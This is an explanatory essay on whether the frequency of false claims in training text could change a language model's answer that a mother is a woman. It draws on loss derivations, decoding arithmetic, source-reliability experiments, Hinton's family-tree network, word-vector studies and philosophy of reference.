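# How the frequency of claims in training text can override a language model's correct answers about basic facts such as family relationships

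## The claim that false text about mothers could change a model's answer

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Such models form the core of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants. These assistants mostly answer simple factual questions correctly. For example, when asked whether a mother is a man or a woman, they answer that a mother is a woman.

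One explanation of that answer is that people have written the same thing in many ways in the text the model learned from. If that is the whole explanation, a model trained on enough text in which mothers are men would have answered "a man". One can take this as a practical warning about false text or, more ambitiously, as proof that the model knows nothing about mothers. No known study has trained a model on such text and then asked it the question, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

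### How a model comes to have an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, the basic units of text, which are typically words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of "un", "believ" and "able". A model's training corpus is the text it learns from. Current models have very large corpora; OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* puts that model's at more than 10 trillion tokens. A statement's claim frequency is the number of times it occurs in the corpus, in any wording.

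In the first and longest stage of training, the model takes a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. This stage produces a base model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes what the base model has learned as an approximation to how language continues given a context, which is much more than a table of stock completions. It is also more than an average of everything people have written, because the context determines which part of the corpus matters.

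Few people talk to a base model, because developers first turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on example answers, human preferences or rewards. Lin warns that post-training alters the same weights that hold the earlier learning, so it shouldn't be pictured as a filter over an untouched core. A fairly small amount of it can have a large effect. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced how two families of models, Pythia and OLMo 2, came to make statements about their own "minds". The stock denial was almost absent from the huge corpus used in the first stage of training but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. Facts about families may differ from statements a model makes about itself, but the finding is a reason to doubt that claim frequency alone determines what an assistant answers.

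An assistant can answer from memory, using only what training stored in its weights. It can also use retrieval, in which the surrounding software fetches web pages or documents while the assistant is answering, and the model reads them as part of the prompt. Lin cites a test in which retrieval raised the factual accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by between 32.6 and 49.0 per cent on a set of questions called FreshQA. False text can reach an answer through either training or retrieval, but the argument about mothers usually concerns recall from memory.

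### The argument

It runs as follows.

1. Developers train a base model to predict the next token of its training corpus.
2. That text is the model's only evidence about mothers.
3. If most of the text said that mothers are men, the best prediction after "A mother is a" would be "man".
4. So the model's correct answer, "woman", reflects what people write and does not come from a check against the world.

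The mother example is an illustration with no known published origin. The writers who come closest to the argument each make only part of it.

The idea behind the opening premise comes from *Talking about large language models* (Shanahan, 2024). Suppose someone prompts a model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it replies "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that, in an important sense, the person has asked which words are most likely to follow the prompt, given the statistics of a vast public body of text, rather than who first walked on the Moon. He compares this with a prompt about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, to which "the Shire" is a good reply. The model predicts the next words in the same way in both cases, even though only the first answer is true of the real world and the second comes from a novel.

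Shanahan says little about how much text it would take to change a model's answer. His closest remark is about post-training, where he suggests that a model trained on human preferences can be thought of as a base model with text that human raters would like added to its corpus, in a large enough quantity to dominate the rest. This is loosely a claim about frequency, but he offers it as a way of thinking and reports no measurement.

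In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, Brette considers a corpus that contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat. He argues that the model will give one answer or the other depending on how the user cues it, so two confident statements produce "a confident contradiction, not doubt". He thinks that selecting only good textbooks would not fix this, because science itself is full of rival theories. Brette does not count claims or hold that the majority wins. If he is right, a corpus with many false sentences about mothers might lead a model to answer "woman" to one prompt and "man" to another, rather than consistently reverse its answer as the argument predicts.

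The closest published example concerns geography. For *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, Freiberger (2025) asked ChatGPT how an error in the training data could survive into an answer, and it gave the capital of Australia as an example. Many people believe that the capital is Sydney. Freiberger explains that if this mistake appears often enough, a model might answer "Sydney", or it might still answer "Canberra" but with less confidence than the facts warrant. A test that records only right and wrong answers would miss the second effect. She calls the example simplified and adds that any decent model gets capitals right, so this example, too, is an illustration and not evidence that the error has occurred.

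### Where the steps are open to dispute

The premise that text is the model's only evidence was nearly true of earlier systems but is less true now. OpenAI lists more than a billion images among the training material of GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists images, audio and video. Pictures of women with babies give a model some evidence about mothers, which probably weakens the premise without removing it. A model has to connect a photograph to the word "mother" largely through what people have written or said nearby, so if the captions in a corpus were thoroughly reversed, it could make the same error about the pictures.

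The premise about training describes a base model better than it describes an assistant. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare language models to Play-Doh, which was first sold as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer adapted it for that use. In the same way, they argue, developers who optimise a model for answering questions have made something more than a predictor of tokens. Whether or not they are right about what a model really is, training on preferred answers gives it a second push towards "woman", one that does not depend on what most of the corpus contains.

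The phrase "a check against the world" combines two things that *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) separates. The people who wrote the text did check, because they had mothers, kept records, contradicted one another and corrected their mistakes. Some effects of that correction survive in the text, and a model that learns from it can inherit them. But after training, a new discrepancy between the model's answers and the world can't affect its output unless somebody gives it retrieval, tools or sensors.

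Reynolds illustrates the contrast with the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory may write it after running a calibrated test, or a model may produce it because such figures are typical of laboratory reports. The words and their truth conditions are the same in both cases, but only the laboratory has a procedure that would have exposed a mistake. By this standard, "a mother is a woman" is fairly well supported in a text-trained model, because generations of people in a position to know have written on the assumption that it is true. The argument is right that the model did no checking of its own, but it goes too far if it implies that the answer has no connection with anyone's checking.

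### A weak claim and a strong one

People who cite the mother example tend to make two claims together. The weak claim is that enough false text would change the model's answer, and the strong claim is that the model therefore does not know what a mother is.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a general version of the weak claim, that models that learn from inaccurate data "will unreflectively reproduce those errors". This is hard to deny in the extreme case, because a model trained only on text that treated mothers as men, down to the pronouns, would have nowhere to get "woman" from. The claim becomes interesting and testable only when "enough" false text is defined. It might mean a majority of all statements on the subject, or a fixed number of documents regardless of the size of the corpus. It might also depend on whether the false statements agree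 with one another, and on what else the corpus contains about birth, daughters and wives. How a predictor divides its probability between contradictory statements can be calculated, but only once these details are specified.

The strong claim requires the extra premise that a system which has only learned to predict text can contain nothing except facts about which words follow which. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) dispute this premise in *Large Language Models*. They illustrate Shanahan's view with the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is", and accept that models owe their good performance on many tasks to a simple training objective. But they argue that a simple objective does not show that what the model learned is simple. In their account, models that get better at prediction come to represent the grammatical structure of a sentence and the relations between its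 concepts, although nobody trained them to do either. They point to a model that saw only lists of moves in a board game and recovered the state of the board and the legal moves. They caution that a model may not actually handle the question about the Netherlands in the way their examples describe, and that their reply does not require the model to "really" understand anything.

That reply seems to answer the extra premise well, but the weak claim still stands, because the rich internal structure a model builds from false text may be wrong in many ways. The reply does suggest that if a model connects "mother" with many other words, a writer who wants to change its answer may have to change more than one sentence.

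Shanahan does not hold the strong claim, though readers have often thought he does. He wrote in his paper that a bare model "does not really know anything", and Grzankowski and colleagues cite the paper as an explicit statement of the view that models only predict tokens. In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects that reading and wishes he had chosen his words more carefully. He is concerned with how people use words such as "belief". He thinks it is reasonable to speak of the knowledge that a bare model encodes but misleading to speak of its beliefs, because that word applies most naturally to a creature that can check something, such as whether a pot is full of water, and then change what it says. He thinks the word becomes more fitting as developers add vision, web access or a robot body.

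Evidence for the weak claim, that false text would change a model's answer, doesn't settle the strong claim, that the answer isn't knowledge. Someone who has never been to Australia and learned its capital from an atlas would say Sydney if every atlas had listed Sydney and every teacher had taught it. Hardly anyone concludes that this person doesn't know the capital is Canberra. Much of what people know depends on testimony in this way. If an answer weren't knowledge just because false text would change it, most people's beliefs about geography wouldn't be knowledge either.

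A defender of the strong claim can correctly point out that the person could look the matter up or travel to Canberra, while a base model can do neither. But that argument depends on the model's inability to check, and experiments on the quantity of false text can't show whether knowledge requires the ability to check. If a model still answered "woman" after training on a great many false statements, that would be evidence against the weak claim for that amount of false text, but a defender of the strong claim could still attribute the unchanged answer to statistics.

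### Three kinds of family fact

Questions about basic family facts differ considerably in what they require of a model, so we may learn little about one kind from experiments on another.

In ordinary usage, "mother" means a female parent, so mothers are female by definition. People seldom write this down, but they take it for granted on nearly every page where a mother appears, by writing "she" and "her" or mentioning a pregnancy. A large number of false statements would have to compete with all of that text. The meaning of a word also depends on how people use it, so if everyone wrote of mothers as men, one could fairly ask whether the model had got a fact wrong or the word had changed its meaning.

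Particular facts concern named individuals, such as the fact that Marie Curie was the mother of Irène Joliot-Curie, and can't be worked out from the meaning of "mother". A model can recall such a fact only if its training text stated or implied it. An obscure family may have only a handful of such passages, compared with thousands for a famous one, so a handful of false passages could match them. Particular facts are also the easiest kind for researchers to study by counting statements and comparing the counts with what a model recalls.

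A user might write that a surgeon is a boy's father and then ask how the surgeon is related to the boy. The question contains the answer, so the model needs only the ordinary meanings of the words. But the question resembles an old riddle in which the surgeon is the boy's mother, and that riddle may appear many times in the model's training text. If the model answers "his mother", familiar text has overridden a fact the user supplied. The training text need not be false for this to happen, since "his mother" is the correct answer to the riddle as it is usually worded.

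## What next-word prediction does with contradictory statements

The argument about mothers assumes that a model's answer follows the balance of what people have written. For an idealised model, we can work out exactly how, because developers train base models to minimise a known quantity, the cross-entropy loss. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (2024) defines the loss at each position in the corpus as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training lowers the total loss over the whole corpus, so it penalises confident wrong predictions heavily.

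### The best prediction when the text disagrees

Suppose that in some corpus "woman" follows the words "A mother is a" n times, "man" follows them m times, and nothing else ever does. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "man", which leaves 1 − q for "woman". The total loss over these passages is

L(q) = −n ln(1 − q) − m ln(q).

Raising q lowers the loss on the m false passages and increases it on the n true ones. The two effects balance where the slope of L is zero:

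n/(1 − q) − m/q = 0, which gives q = m/(n + m).

The slope is negative below this value and positive above it, so the minimum is at this value. The best probability for "man" is therefore its share of the continuations. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves that, with any number of contexts and continuations, the best probability for each continuation in a given context is the proportion of times it followed that context.

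If the text contains 1,000,000 true continuations and 200,000 false ones, the best probability for the false word, "man", is 200,000/1,200,000, or one in six, and the average loss per passage is about 0.45. A model that gave the true word 99 per cent and "man" 1 per cent would have an average loss of about 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that gave each word an even chance. The calculation doesn't depend on which statement is true, so as a model gets better at this task, its probabilities move towards the proportions in the text.

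### From probabilities to an answer

The model outputs a list of probabilities, and the software around it then chooses a word. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, so in the example it gives "man" one time in six. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, so it never gives "man". Many systems use a setting called temperature to sharpen or flatten the probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them, which reduces "man" to one time in 26.

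The two methods also respond differently as false text accumulates. With sampling, the false answer becomes steadily more common, appearing a third of the time at 500,000 false continuations and half the time at 1,000,000. With greedy decoding, the answer stays the same until the false text passes half of the total, and then it flips completely. A test that used only greedy decoding would not detect any effect from 900,000 false statements, although the model's probability for "man" had risen to 47 per cent.

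The threshold of one half holds only if each side always uses the same word. Suppose the false statements are divided equally between "man", "male" and "father". Greedy decoding picks the single most likely token, so the answer flips only when one false word becomes more common than "woman". That takes more than 3,000,000 false statements, three quarters of the total. The split doesn't change how often sampling produces a false word, because that depends on the combined number of false statements. If instead half the true statements said "woman" and half said "female", while all the false ones said "man", greedy decoding would flip once false statements passed a third of the total. Claim frequency, which counts a statement in any wording, therefore doesn't determine the most likely next word.

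The same arithmetic applies when the false statements disagree in substance. If some texts said that a mother is a man, others a robot and others a tree, each false answer would compete with the other two as well as with the true one. When all the false text follows one rule, the false answers don't compete with each other. Researchers have measured this difference in models trained on known mixtures of true and false text.

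### Where the false text appears

Everything so far treats "A mother is a" as the whole context, but a model predicts from all the text that came before, including its style and any sign of where it came from. Suppose that most of the false statements in the example come from one internet forum:

| Where the text appears | "woman" | "man" | Share of "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum | 10,000 | 190,000 | 95% |
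| Everywhere else | 990,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 16.7% |

The derivation now applies to each row separately. An ideal model assigns "man" a probability of 1 per cent when it recognises an encyclopedic question and 95 per cent when the question is in the forum's slang. Greedy decoding then produces "man" for the slang question, even though only a sixth of the corpus supports that answer. Brette expected this kind of contradiction between prompts.

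Most questions contain weaker clues. If a question contains no clue, the probability goes back to one in six. If it contains a phrase that is more common in the forum than elsewhere, the model should put more weight on the forum's row. In this example, the most likely answer changes once the phrase is about five and a half times as common in the forum as elsewhere.

More false text in the forum makes little difference to the encyclopedic answer. Ten million more false posts would raise the false share of the whole corpus to 91 per cent, but the share in the row for everything else would still be 1 per cent. This is a problem for the argument's third premise, that "man" becomes the best prediction once it is the majority answer in the training text. The best prediction depends on the majority among texts that resemble the prompt, which can differ from the majority in the corpus in either direction.

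### Evidence that models distinguish truthful sources

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether trained models do anything like this. It proposed that a model groups similar writers into "personas", some more truthful than others, infers from the prompt which persona is likely to be writing, and continues the text as that persona would. This was an alternative to the view that a model will repeat the most frequent statement regardless of its truth.

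Their first experiments used Alpaca, a small assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to predict, from the question alone, whether the coming answer would be truthful. It scored about 65 per cent on a measure called F1, better than guessing but far from reliable. They then trained Alpaca further on true answers to 80 per cent of the questions and tested it on the rest, which covered unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39 per cent of its answers truthful before this training and 74 per cent after. When they trained it on false answers instead, the share fell to 10 per cent.

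Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise truthfulness, so practice at answering questions can't explain the gain. Part of the gain may still come from the test itself. Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, the harmful effect carried over more clearly than the helpful one. Human ratings fell from 54 to 31 per cent after untruthful training, but rose only to 59 per cent after truthful training, well within the margin of error.

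Their second set of experiments comes closer to the forum example, because they controlled all the training text. They invented four arithmetic operators, each with one true and one false meaning, so the same symbol applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 by addition or 1 by subtraction. They trained a small model on equations that each began with a label for the "agent" who had written it. Some agents appeared with only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested how the model would complete those agents' equations with the fourth.

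When the other agents fell into a truthful group and an untruthful one, the model gave mostly true answers for an agent who had been truthful on the first three operators. It gave false answers even for that agent when the other agents were each truthful about a different pair of operators, so that there was no consistently truthful group. In both cases, the training text contained the true meaning of the fourth operator. Classifiers applied to the model's activations could recover both the true answer and the false one, whichever agent was writing. The model seems to have computed both answers and selected one to fit the agent.

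Separate counts for each source could produce the forum example but not this result, because there were no counts for that agent with that operator. A model that generalises in this way might answer "man" in the style of a forum that had never discussed mothers, if the forum was wrong about other things and the claim appeared elsewhere. However, the experiment labelled every equation with its author, which made the task easier than it is on the web, where a model has to infer the source from the writing.

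Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that training favours such grouping because false statements tend to appear together, so a model that detects one can better predict the next statement. In a collection of news articles, they found that two event mentions from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is rather indirect evidence about errors, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a meeting never took place would count as certain-false.

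They also trained small models on pairs of facts whose answers were either both correct or both random. The models developed an internal signal that separated true pairs from false ones and used it to adjust their confidence in the second answer. But the "true" answer in this experiment was the most frequent one for each subject, while the false answers varied at random. If the most frequent statement about mothers were that they are men, a signal learned this way would presumably mark that statement as true.

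### Learning more from some sources than from others

In the work on personas, the source affects which answer a model gives. The source may also affect how much the model learns from a statement. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, mainly with the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters (weights).

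They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and wrote "definitions" stating which string stood for whom. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings, representing two sources. In the first stage of training, the model learned from definitions together with questions and answers about the people. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers. A definition with the second tag might state that a string stood for Socrates while the answers described someone else. In the second stage, the model received new definitions with both tags but no questions, so it had only the tags to indicate which definitions were reliable.

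Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new people better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it also appeared in several other models, more strongly in larger ones. It disappeared when the two tags were equally reliable in the first stage. In one test, the model learned definitions with a new tag better than those with the reliable tag, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. They used only toy data and left testing on the kind of data real models learn from to future work.

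If the effect holds for real corpora, a false statement from a source that is often wrong would influence the model less than its frequency suggests, and m/(n + m) would overstate the damage. But a tag was reliable in this experiment because it agreed with the rest of the training data, which was the only standard available to the model. A small number of false pages about mothers might lose influence in an ordinary corpus because they would conflict with the rest of it, but accurate pages might lose influence for the same reason in a corpus where most pages treated mothers as men. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make false claims look well supported.

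Any such preference also doesn't guarantee that a model will judge the sources in its prompt well. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models several sources with competing answers, and none of the models consistently relied on the trustworthy one. Some Llama models favoured whichever source came first, while GPT-4o often favoured the last.

### Why real models depart from the ideal

The formula m/(n + m) describes a model that has reached the lowest possible loss. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) attributes real models' higher loss to limits on optimisation, data and what a model can represent.

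Limited capacity can prevent a model from keeping two contexts apart. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the same sentence about "he" is equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time. A model that couldn't distinguish the forum from an encyclopedia would likewise give "man" one chance in six everywhere. Modern models use far more context, but they must also store a huge variety of other information in the same weights.

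Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Developers usually put most of a corpus through a model only once or a few times, and each pass changes the weights slightly. That is enough for the model to learn a sentence that occurs a million times, but one that occurs twice may have little effect. Stopping early may also affect how the model treats sources of differing reliability. In the small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, individual facts took only a few steps to learn, while the signal separating true from false emerged much later. If training stopped between those stages, the model would give the common answer without adjusting it to the reliability of the surrounding text.

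The third departure comes from related sentences. The derivation treats each context separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Most prompts that people type never occur word for word in the corpus, so the model has to answer from what it learned in other contexts. Sentences in which a mother is "she" or gives birth can therefore raise the probability of "woman" after "A mother is a", even if none of them contains that phrase. For a definitional fact this is probably the largest departure, and it favours the true answer as long as the related sentences are true.

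Post-training changes the probabilities again. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well and the post-trained model's matched less well. They add that post-training reduces some errors copied from the training text, including common misconceptions. Post-training could therefore turn a base model that gave "man" a one-in-six probability into an assistant that almost never said it.

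### Rare facts and common ones

A model can also produce false statements when its corpus contains none. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a theorem about this for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday. The name of an obscure person's mother is a similar case.

If a corpus has 1,000 statements about who is whose mother, and 200 of them give a fact that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20 per cent of further statements of this kind would give facts that the corpus doesn't contain. This is the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result. A calibrated model, one whose probabilities match the frequencies of claims in real text, therefore has to give about 20 per cent of its probability to claims that aren't in the corpus. It has no basis for separating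 the few true ones from the many plausible falsehoods, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to falsehoods. By the theorem, the rate of false statements is at least the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, minus the model's miscalibration and some terms that are small when the corpus is large and there are far more possible falsehoods than facts.

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer prompts and can reply "I don't know". If 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

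Kalai and Vempala's theorem supports the argument about mothers less than the paper's title might suggest. They find no statistical reason for a model to make errors about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, or about systematic facts, which follow from rules, as in arithmetic. "A mother is a woman" is common and close to systematic. They suggest that limited capacity could cause errors about repeated facts, such as the titles of published articles, but they didn't measure this.

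They also assume that the training text is free of errors, so the theorem does not establish how much false text would change an answer that most of the corpus supports. Kalai and colleagues list copied errors ("garbage in, garbage out") as a further cause of false answers, but do not analyze them formally because they consider the principle self-evident. By the earlier formula, very little false text would mislead an ideal model about a fact stated only once. One false statement about an obscure person's mother would raise the probability of the wrong name to a half, and a second giving the same name would make it the most likely answer.

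## How a model learns what a mother is

People seldom write that a mother is a woman, so a model has to learn it from ordinary sentences. "My mother left her keys" links "mother" to "her". "Sarah gave birth in May, and the boy has his mother's eyes" links it to giving birth and to a name that appears with "she" in other texts. "His father wanted to sell the house but his mother refused" contrasts it with "father", which often appears with "he".

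Explicit statements can even be misleading, because people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out what is usual. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". A program that only counted such phrases would conclude that most nurses are men. The word vectors they studied, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the words that appear near them, still put "nurse" closer to the female words. Similarly, a model can learn that mothers are female even though few people write "female mother".

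A small amount of accurate text calls a man a mother. *The Queen (on the application of TT) v Registrar General* (McFarlane, 2019) was the first case to require a definition of "mother" in English common law. McFarlane observed that the law had always regarded the person who gave birth as the mother. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that the registrar had correctly recorded Alfred McConnell, a trans man who had given birth, as "mother" on his son's birth certificate (Brown, 2021, *Trans Parenthood and the Meaning of ‘Mother’, ‘Father’ and ‘Parent’*).

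### Hinton's family trees

An early experiment showed that a network can learn features of a family that it was never explicitly given. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees of twelve people each, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape, so each English person had an Italian counterpart. With twelve relations (father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece), the trees yielded 104 facts, only 12 of which give somebody's mother, such as "Colin's mother is Victoria".

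The network received a person and a relation, such as Colin and "aunt", and had to output every person who fit, in this case Colin's two aunts. Each person and each relation had its own input unit, so before training nothing marked Colin as more similar to his sister Charlotte than to an Italian grandfather. The 24 person units fed into six units, and the 12 relation units fed into another six. Six units were too few to reserve one for each person, so the network had to represent people by features they shared. Two further layers combined the person and relation representations and led to 24 output units, one for each possible answer.

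Hinton held back four facts and trained the network on the other 100, going through them 1,500 times. The network then answered all 100 correctly. It also got all four held-out facts right in one run, and three of the four in a second run that started from different random weights. Four questions is a very small test, and later researchers found that the network generalised poorly when many facts were missing. But the network could not have got these answers right by counting which people appeared together. In training, the person in each held-out question had appeared with other people but never with the correct answer, so counting would have favoured a wrong answer.

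The weights showed that one of the six units representing people distinguished the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, which let the network apply what it learned about one family to the other. Another unit recorded a person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third recorded the branch of the family. No training fact mentioned generations or branches, but they are useful because they support what Hinton calls micro-inferences, such as inferring that if a woman belongs to the oldest generation, so does her husband.

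None of the six person units encoded sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relation already determines the sex of the answer. Colin's mother and Charlotte's mother are both women, so the child's sex doesn't help predict the answer. One of the six relation units did encode sex, and it only predicted whether the answer would be male or female.

That unit is the closest thing in the experiment to "a mother is a woman", and the network formed it without having any word for "woman". It grouped "mother" with "wife", "daughter", "sister", "aunt" and "niece" because the same people filled those roles. So many of the other 92 facts helped the network learn the 12 facts about mothers. Hinton suggested describing such a unit by listing the people for whom it is active, which avoids the question of whether the network understands what "old" means.

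Current language models encounter family relations in a less neutral form. *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (2026) gave models pairs of kinship problems built on the same 500 family graphs. In one pair, the familiar version states that Ben is a parent of Eric and that Julia and Ben are siblings, and asks how Julia is related to Eric. The other version defines "nuk" as "is a parent of" and "wug" as "are siblings", and states the same facts with those words. The answer to both is "aunt", but the study found that presentation made a difference. Vocabulary may not be the only cause, because the invented version also uses formal notation and defines a word that the problem never needs. Still, a modern model's ability to solve kinship problems seems to depend partly on whether they are presented in a familiar form.

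### A male–female direction in word vectors

Hinton's network learned from tidy facts, but *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reports something similar in a network trained to predict words in 320 million words of broadcast news. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result very close to the vector for "queen". If many pairs behave this way, roughly the same step leads from each male word to its female counterpart, and that step can be called a male–female direction.

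Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for this direction in word vectors trained on Google News, using ten pairs of words, including "mother" and "father". A single direction accounted for most of the variation in the differences between paired words. They also asked people for words that are male or female by definition, such as "waitress", then sorted each word by whether its vector was closer to that of "mother" or "father". This gave the right sex for 91 per cent of the words.

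The same test gave the expected sex for 85 per cent of words that people considered only stereotypically male or female, such as "sewing" and "football". The vectors also completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". A direction learned from text therefore mixes what "mother" means with what writers tend to say about mothers, and the vectors contain no label that separates definition from prejudice.

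Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for the direction in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They treat each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or royal, and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. "Pregnant" would then be more common near "queen" than near "king" by the same factor that it is more common near "woman" than near "man". Thousands of neighbouring words carry the signal, so removing a few pairings should do little harm. Earlier work had found that analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" survive when researchers remove the pairings of masculine words with their feminine counterparts. In the theoretical model, they also survived the removal of pairings like "queen" with "woman". By the same reasoning, "mother" would probably stay on the female side even if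 every passage in which it appears near "woman" were deleted.

The arithmetic that turns "king" into "queen" is less reliable than it looks, though. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, point out that the standard software cannot return any word that appears in the question. When they removed this restriction, accuracy on the usual set of analogies fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the program returned a word from the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The shift from male to female is therefore real but often too small to reach the correct word. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that this shift is not parallel across word pairs in practice, partly because words have other uses ("to grandfather a regulation"). These vectors also give each word one fixed position, whereas a current model's internal representation of "mother"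 changes with the sentence around it. They are good evidence that ordinary text carries information about what such words mean, but weaker evidence about how an assistant would answer a question.

### Three altered corpora

In the argument about mothers, text that "said that mothers are men" could describe very different corpora, which should have different effects. The effects described below are predictions from the theory and the small experiments above, not results.

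In the *swapped corpus*, a program exchanges "mother" and "father" wherever they occur and changes nothing else. In the *repeated-sentence corpus*, someone adds "a mother is a man" many times and leaves the rest unchanged. In the *false-family corpus*, someone adds false claims about one person's mother, such as that Irène Joliot-Curie's mother was Anna Nowak, an invented person.

| Prompt | Swapped corpus | Repeated-sentence corpus | False-family corpus |
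|---|---|---|---|
| "A mother is a" | "man" | "man", with enough copies | no change |
| "Is a mother a man or a woman?" | a man | uncertain | a woman |
| "The mother picked up", then a pronoun | "his" | "her" | "her" |
| "Who was Irène Joliot-Curie's mother?" | Pierre Curie | Marie Curie | Anna Nowak, with enough false passages |

The prediction for the swapped corpus is the safest. In Hinton's network, nothing about the "mother" unit is female before training, so exchanging the labels "mother" and "father" would only rename two units. The trained network would group "mother" with "husband" and "uncle". A language model also begins with random weights, so if each word is a single token, it should answer questions about mothers as it would otherwise have answered them about fathers. Related words such as "mum" and "maternal" would complicate this a little, because they would still appear with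 pregnancies unless the program exchanged them too. The sentence "a mother is a man" would be as rare in this corpus as "a father is a man" is in ordinary text. The model's answer would change because the pronouns, births and names that accompany each word had been exchanged.

The repeated sentence "A mother is a man" has none of that support. A model should still learn to complete it with "man", because few texts contain the words "A mother is a", and those that do probably continue with something other than "woman". If the opening occurred 5,000 times and someone added 50,000 copies of the false sentence, "man" would follow it in at least about 91 per cent of cases, and an ideal model would give "man" that probability. But the copies provide no evidence about what follows "The mother picked up". Millions of ordinary sentences would still make "her" the best prediction there, and training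 on them would penalise a model that treated "mother" as male in general. The model would therefore probably memorise the false sentence as an exception and continue to call mothers "she" elsewhere.

The model's answer to the direct question is harder to predict. The question resembles the added sentence in wording and subject, but the model could also answer it from everything else it has learned about mothers. Because the model uses the same weights for both, a very large number of copies of the sentence might change the answer. The theory of Korchinski and colleagues doesn't settle this. They tested the effect of removing a few pairings, and one enormously inflated pairing of "mother" with "man" could have more influence than a missing one.

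False claims about one family should not change what a model learns "mother" means. They may even reinforce the meaning, since each one is likely to call Anna Nowak "she". Their effect on the model's answer about that family depends on the competing text, including passages that only imply the true answer. In Hinton's family trees, for example, a reader can also infer that Colin's mother is Victoria from the facts that his father is James and James's wife is Victoria. A false claim about a well-documented family competes with many passages that imply the truth in this way.

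### Whether the word has changed its meaning

The swapped corpus gives the clearest reversal, but one can object that a model trained on it makes no mistake when it outputs "A mother is a man." Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. In the swapped corpus, "mother" is used the way "father" is used in English, so mothers grow beards and marry women. "A mother is a man" is then true in the language of that corpus, and a model that produces it has learned the language correctly. Similarly, a German speaker who calls arsenic *Gift* is correct, because the word means "poison" in German.

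Externalism, a theory quite different from Wittgenstein's, leads to the same conclusion. It holds that what a word refers to depends on its history in a community of speakers and need not match what any one speaker believes. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) draw on this view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* Their example is Luke, whose only belief about the mathematician Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. When Luke repeats this claim, he says something false about Peano, because the name reached him through a chain of speakers that goes back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model trained on the same sentence may be in Luke's position, even though its only input is text, but they don't claim to have proved it.

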